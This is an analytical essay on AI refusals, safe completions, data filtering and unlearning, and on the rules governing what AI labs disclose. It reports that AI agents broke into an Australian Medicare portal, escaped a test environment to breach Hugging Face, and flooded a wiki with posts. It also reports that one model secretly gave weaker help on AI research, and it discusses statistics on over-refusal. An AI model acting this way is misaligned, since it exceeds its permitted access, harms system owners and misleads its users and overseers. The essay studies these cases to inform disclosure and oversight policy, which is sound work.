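Participants liked full answers best, even when they imagined having a bad motive. Flat refusals got the worst ratings, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial answers lowered these ratings less than half as much as refusals did. The imagined motive made very little difference overall, though refusals bothered people more when they imagined a bad one.

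A partial answer may cause less reactance because it doesn't look like a prohibition. In this study, partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. That makes them less annoying but also less honest, since a person with a good reason for asking may not realise that they need to look elsewhere. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom gave partial answers unprompted. Several of the systems that developers use to score answers during training also ranked partial answers last, so training may discourage them even though they are the kind of refusal that users mind least.

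The study can't show how a real attacker would react. Its participants were paid to play a part, and they saw prewritten answers to questions the researchers had worded to sound harmless. A person angry that a chatbot refused to tell a joke may forget it within minutes, but someone planning a crime has a reason to keep trying.

### OpenAI's move to safe completions

OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests when it introduced GPT-5 in 2025. It had mostly trained earlier models to answer or refuse based on the request. This works badly for dual-use questions, because a worried parent and a poisoner can ask the same thing. The new method, "safe completion", trains the model to assess its own answer instead. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous together, for example, the model can say which ones to keep apart without explaining how to produce the most gas.

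*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written safety rules. It then practises answering and receives a score for each answer. Unsafe content lowers the score in proportion to its severity, and helpful content raises it, whether the model helps directly or suggests a safe alternative.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, o3, on dual-use questions and much more helpful. Its unsafe answers were also usually less severe. This is an advantage over training a model only to answer or refuse, because such a model may give a complete answer whenever it misjudges a request. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but OpenAI also found the benefit in controlled experiments comparing the two training methods.

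Safe completion probably reduces annoyance too, judging by what Zheng and colleagues found about partial answers. Other researchers would rather keep refusals and improve them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes making models explain their refusals and offer a constructive alternative, without answering more of the original request.

### Two restrictions that made the news

At the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that the chatbot displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. 404 Media found five threads about the name on a conspiracy theory forum. The refusal was mysterious partly because nobody knew which David Mayer it concerned.

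Users soon found more blocked names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Willison (2024) noted that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT had defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had settled a dispute with OpenAI. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI fixed the problem with "David Mayer" but would not explain why the other names stayed blocked.

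This was a small Streisand effect. The block was easy to notice and took seconds to test, and without an explanation, people were left to guess at the reason. If OpenAI meant to protect people who had complained, it instead put their names in the news. But the names were never secret, and the block did not affect software that used OpenAI's models directly. The incident shows that a strange refusal can attract attention, but it does not show whether refusing to explain a weapon leads more people to look for one.

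Hiding a restriction can also cause trouble. In June 2026, users learned from Fable 5's 319-page safety document that the model would give weaker help with some work on advanced AI without telling them. Fortune (2026) described the backlash. Researchers complained that they had paid for help without knowing it was worse than usual, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Within two days of the release, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that it told users when they were getting a weaker model.

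Anthropic kept the restriction itself because it worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. Most of the anger was about the secrecy, which fits Jansen and Martin's point that covering up censorship works only until someone exposes it. A user who sees a notice can try another tool or apply for more access. A malicious user can do the same, but anyone determined enough to misuse a model would probably notice poor answers anyway.

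### Do refusals lead to harmful searching?

None of these studies followed people after a refusal to see whether they sought the harmful information from a search engine or another model. Zheng and colleagues recorded what people thought of an answer, and the uplift trials recorded how well people did a task.

One result from the laboratory trial hints that people may overvalue a model they can't use. Between the second week and the eighth, Hong and colleagues' internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had models came to think them less helpful. The internet-only group knew that others had models, so their growing belief resembles people's attraction to a withheld speech or film. But they were struggling with a difficult task and had never received a refusal.

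A user could also infer from a refusal that they have asked about something important. Beam's figures suggest how strong that signal might be. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a topic is dangerous. If Beam declines 88.9% of questions on dangerous topics and 18.5% of questions on harmless ones, a refusal raises the user's estimate to about 35%. That is a noticeable increase, but it gives the user no method, and most people who ask how to make a weapon already know that the subject is dangerous. Refusing harmless questions annoys honest users, but it also makes each refusal less informative.

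Researchers could test for backfire directly by randomly giving people a flat refusal, a partial answer or a full answer on a mildly sensitive subject, and then recording what they looked up over the next week. They would have to avoid the most dangerous subjects for ethical reasons, but they could still find out whether refusals usually end a search or move it elsewhere.

### Removing the knowledge from a model

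A developer can avoid many refusals by keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, as some researchers have proposed for data on pathogens. The model then has much less to reveal, and users may never see a message saying that something is off limits. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on open-weight models, which need it most because their developers can't supervise how people use them. It concludes that filtering the data before training builds in safeguards that are hard to tamper with.

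That conclusion makes sense because a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge it withholds. If filtering kept the knowledge out of the model, someone who wants to restore it has to supply it. But filtering doesn't remove copies of the same material from the internet, and a model may keep an ability without the related data, as ESM3 did. All of these safeguards can fail, and Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

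If a model has already learned something, its developer can try "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular training data. The surest way is to train a new model without the data, but that is expensive. Most methods instead adjust the existing model and try to make it behave as a retrained one would.

Researchers in machine unlearning use "Streisand effect" in an unusual sense, to describe a removal that leaves a trace rather than one that attracts publicity. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) explains that if the adjusted model differs too much from a retrained one, its odd behaviour can reveal information about what the developer removed. *Machine Unlearning* (2024) attributes this to excessive unlearning, which changes the model's parameters so much that an attacker may notice. Similarly, a missing search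 result can reveal who asked Google to hide an article.

Even careful unlearning can reveal that a record was removed. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) tested whether an attacker could tell that a particular person's record had been in the training data before its removal. On one model that was otherwise good at protecting privacy, the attack scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A patient who asks a hospital to delete a record could be worse off than if they had left it alone, because the deletion may reveal that they were a patient.

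The trace matters less when a company removes a broad subject such as weapons, because people expect AI companies to restrict it and an attacker learns very little from finding the gap. It would matter more if a lab had trained a model on an unpublished method of attack and later tried to remove it, since an attacker could learn where to look from such a narrow gap. A lab can avoid that risk by keeping unpublished methods of attack out of the training data of any model it plans to release.

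## Rules and procedures for deciding what an AI lab publishes

A lab that keeps a dangerous method out of its models still has to decide whether to tell anyone about it. As of late 2026, the law mostly leaves that choice to the lab. The main rules, in California and the European Union, require companies to describe the risks of the models they release and to report serious accidents. They don't specify what a lab should do with a newly discovered attack on encryption or an alarming result in biology.

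### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. When one of these developers releases a new model, it must publish a summary of how it assessed the risk of catastrophe, what it found and how much outsiders took part. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. Labs can include the summary in a system card, the safety document they publish with a model.

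Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The table compares SB 53 with that chapter, using the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What a company may cut from published documents | Trade secrets, and details that could harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
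| Whether it must describe the cuts | Yes, with reasons, as far as it safely can | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |
| Who receives the report | A state emergency office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |

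California's SB 53 tells the public more about what a company has withheld, while the EU's rules give the regulator more of the withheld material itself. SB 53 requires the company to give a reason for withholding material, which is useful, but the company can cite both public safety and trade secrets at once. It must also keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare that version with the published one.

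SB 53 ties publication to a model's release, so it didn't require Anthropic and OpenAI to publish the cryptographic weaknesses they found with unreleased models. A large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of late amendments. The law lets a lab stay silent publicly about a danger it has found, but prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, such as a claim that its models pose none.

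The law excludes risk from information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. The exclusion resembles the comparison with the internet in uplift trials, and the exception prevents a lab from excusing its own model by pointing to a rival's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both sets of rules, uses a similar baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as other companies' models improve.

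### Guidance and company policies

Before these laws, researchers had only advice. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, recommended in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* that research leaders consider possible harms early in a project and that conferences review risky papers separately. That advice suited a field in which most important results became conference papers, but it helps less when a company never planned to submit a result for publication.

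The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which is draft voluntary guidance, recommends that developers publish as much about their tests as they can "without introducing risks to public safety". It also recommends that they describe their safeguards without giving so much detail that the safeguards stop working. Each lab still has to decide how much detail is safe to publish.

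The draft is more specific about outsiders who find flaws in AI models. It tells developers to publish a policy for receiving reports, promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow it in good faith, and pay rewards. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed similar protections, along with a standard form for reports and a central body to pass them on. A central body would help because a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards may also work on others, so reporting it to only one company could leave the other companies' models exposed.

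Some company policies are firmer commitments than others. Anthropic firmly promises to withhold its reports of software flaws for no more than 135 days. OpenAI's governance framework is looser about accidents. It has staff check whether the law requires a report and then whether any other outreach is "advisable", but it sets no deadline of its own for telling the victim.

### Six questions to ask about a dangerous finding

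The evidence from software, biology and cryptography suggests a more definite procedure. A lab should answer these questions in writing, in this order:

1. **How soon will others find the result?** The 2017 rates for software flaws are probably too low for anything that today's leading models can find. If the result came from a general improvement in AI, the best guide is how far behind the lab's rivals are.
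2. **Can defenders act, and how fast?** Programmers may need weeks to fix a flaw, but replacing a cryptographic method takes years, and some biological dangers may never have a remedy.
3. **What is the least detail that lets them act?** A hospital choosing which encryption to replace needs the name of the weak algorithm, but not the mathematics of the attack.
4. **Can the finding's existence stay hidden?** It probably can't if dozens of organisations must prepare for it. In that case the lab should make a clear announcement before rumours start. Otherwise it should say nothing, since a hint attracts attention without helping anyone defend themselves.
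5. **Who reviews the decision?** At least one reviewer should have nothing to gain from either secrecy or publicity.
6. **When does the restriction end?** The lab should choose a date or an event at the start, and need fresh approval to extend it.

The first two answers matter most together. If others are likely to find the result before defenders are ready, secrecy alone will probably fail. The lab then has to use the delay that secrecy provides to help defenders prepare faster, which usually means telling someone about the result.

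### Three invented findings

Suppose a lab's unreleased model finds a flaw in a program that plays video on a billion phones. Rivals have similar models, so the lab assumes a 50% chance that someone else will find the flaw within a year. At that rate, the chance is about 8% during the 45 days the program's maker needs to write a fix. The lab should immediately tell the maker everything, including how to exploit the flaw, because the maker needs a working attack to test the fix. The lab can then follow Project Zero's deadlines for publishing the details, or publish much sooner if criminals are already using the flaw.

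This case hardly needs a special review, and no panel could discuss every flaw found by a scan as large as Anthropic's. A published standing policy works better, with reviewers handling only the exceptions.

Suppose a model predicts a change that would let a familiar virus escape the existing vaccine, and a new vaccine would take eight years. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, there is a 57% chance that someone else will find the result within those eight years. Secrecy still helps a great deal, because on average someone else would know the result for only 2.6 of the eight years, whereas publication would expose people for all eight.

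None of this helps unless someone develops the vaccine. The lab should first ask a few virologists to check the prediction, since a botulinum toxin thought in 2013 to resist treatment turned out to be treatable. If the prediction holds, the lab should tell health agencies and vaccine developers. They need to know what changed in the virus, and that is nearly the whole secret, so choosing recipients carefully matters more than removing details. Tiered access suits this case. A public announcement would mainly show attackers where to look. Research funders may need a private warning if other scientists could make the same change by accident.

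The restriction should end if the prediction proves wrong, a vaccine becomes available or someone else publishes the result. External biosecurity experts should also reconsider it every year. Otherwise an eight-year secret could become permanent because nobody remembered to review it.

A lab might find that its new model completes 70% of simulated break-ins at power plants, up from 20% for its predecessor. Publishing the score would reveal no method and, like OpenAI's announcement about Astra, would probably do little to spur attackers or rivals. Power companies would learn from it that they have less time to prepare than they thought.

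When a lab tests whether a model can attack a simulated power plant, it should publish the score and explain how the simulation differs from a real plant, but withhold the test tasks and the records of successful attacks. It should tell power companies the result before releasing the model. An outside evaluator should repeat the test, because a frightening score is also good publicity for the lab. The lab should publish such scores on a fixed schedule, whether they are high or low, so that readers can't infer a high score from a missing one. If the test covered a single brand of control equipment, the lab should name only the general category, to avoid directing attackers to that brand.

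### Incidents that embarrass a lab

A lab may want to withhold information because an attacker could use it, or merely because it looks bad. To tell the two apart, the lab can ask what a malicious reader could do with the information that they couldn't do before. If the answer is nothing, safety is not a reason to withhold it.

OpenAI faced this problem repeatedly in 2026. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes the company as saying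 it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

OpenAI's failure to disclose the episode backfired in one respect, because it became part of the story. But outsiders can't count the cases in which silence kept an incident from becoming public.

On 16 September OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing unintended model behaviour. OpenAI published it with six reports covering the previous six months. This was a real improvement, because in the short term the reports could only embarrass the company. But OpenAI had announced the plan only after outsiders exposed the wiki episode, and it still chooses which incidents to report.

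The breach of an Australian government website shows more clearly when safety no longer justifies silence. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

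| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
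| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Albanese at first said the breach happened on 18 July. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He also objected that it had done so by email to a generic address. The damage seems to have been small. The government reported that the agent had accessed no personal information, and a minister called the data "not particularly sensitive".

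There was a good reason not to announce the breach publicly in August, because the portal still had the flaw and other attackers might have looked for it. But that risk was also the best reason to tell Services Australia immediately, since only the agency could close the portal. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs, which may explain why it took weeks to notice, but not why 29 days passed between the internal record and the email.

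The email was useful because it described what the agent had done, reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. That would be normal for an outside researcher who had found a flaw, but a company whose own agent has broken into a government system should also phone someone senior. The agency was slow too, taking almost 36 hours to see the message.

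The new rules might not have helped. SB 53 covers incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Nothing reported about the Medicare breach fits those categories. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a deadline counted from 12 August would have passed on the 17th. But the code probably doesn't cover an unreleased model's attack on an Australian website, and the report would have gone to European officials. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to notify the owner of a computer its agent broke into. That duty would be simple to add, and a private notice would reveal almost nothing to attackers.

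### The dismissal of three researchers

Outside investigators can check a lab's account of an incident only if the lab's employees can talk to them. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, which published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

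Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers and called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited his communication with METR as the reason, although "talking to METR" was his job. Their joint letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring AI systems can still be monitored, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. They also fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged other employees from disagreeing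 openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. People can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more harshly against employees who annoy it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the policy, what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

OpenAI's general concern is legitimate, because a lab that knows of unfixed software flaws can't let every employee decide alone who should hear about them. But an evaluator depends on employees for much of what it learns, and people who fear dismissal will probably tell it less, whatever the true reason in this case. The lab and the evaluator could reduce both problems by agreeing on what staff may share before an investigation starts. Someone outside the managers' chain of command could settle disputes.

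Whistleblower law offers limited protection. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the permitted recipients. The EU code likewise mentions retaliation only against people who inform the authorities.

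### Who should judge a lab's secrecy?

A lab has a conflict of interest in deciding what to withhold, because secrecy can also protect its reputation and its lead over rivals. Critics therefore argue that labs should not judge their own secrecy.

In the first hours after a discovery, only the lab knows about it, so the lab has to decide whether to publish. Outside reviewers such as the NSA have interests of their own, and each additional person who knows a secret could leak it. These are good reasons to let the lab decide first, but not to let it decide alone for months or years.

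Several remedies could limit its discretion:

- **Outside audits.** A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. The final law has no such requirement. Auditors could compare redacted documents with the full versions, which would make the duty to explain redactions much harder to evade.
- **Larger penalties.** The same late amendments that made some assessments confidential cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.
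- **Independent panels.** The review group that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers is a useful model. For a secret finding, members could promise to protect the method but keep the right to publish their verdict, including any dissent. That would partly answer Soghoian's complaint that secrecy prevents outside experts from challenging the labs.
- **Monitors inside the lab.** The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. Monitors could notice a finding or an incident that the lab never submits to a panel, provided that the lab can't dismiss them for unwelcome conclusions.
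- **Protected reporting.** The experts who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets.

Panels and monitors seem most useful for dangerous findings because they can examine the evidence without making it public. Incidents need a simpler rule that requires the lab to tell the victim within a few days and publish an account once the flaw is fixed.

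Labs could also publish how many findings they are withholding in each broad category, and how long they have withheld them. Attackers would learn very little from a total such as "four in cybersecurity, the oldest from March," but readers could see whether temporary secrets were becoming permanent. From January 2027, California will publish anonymous yearly figures on critical safety incidents, but SB 53 defines those incidents so narrowly that a year with several breaches like the one in Australia could still produce a total of zero.
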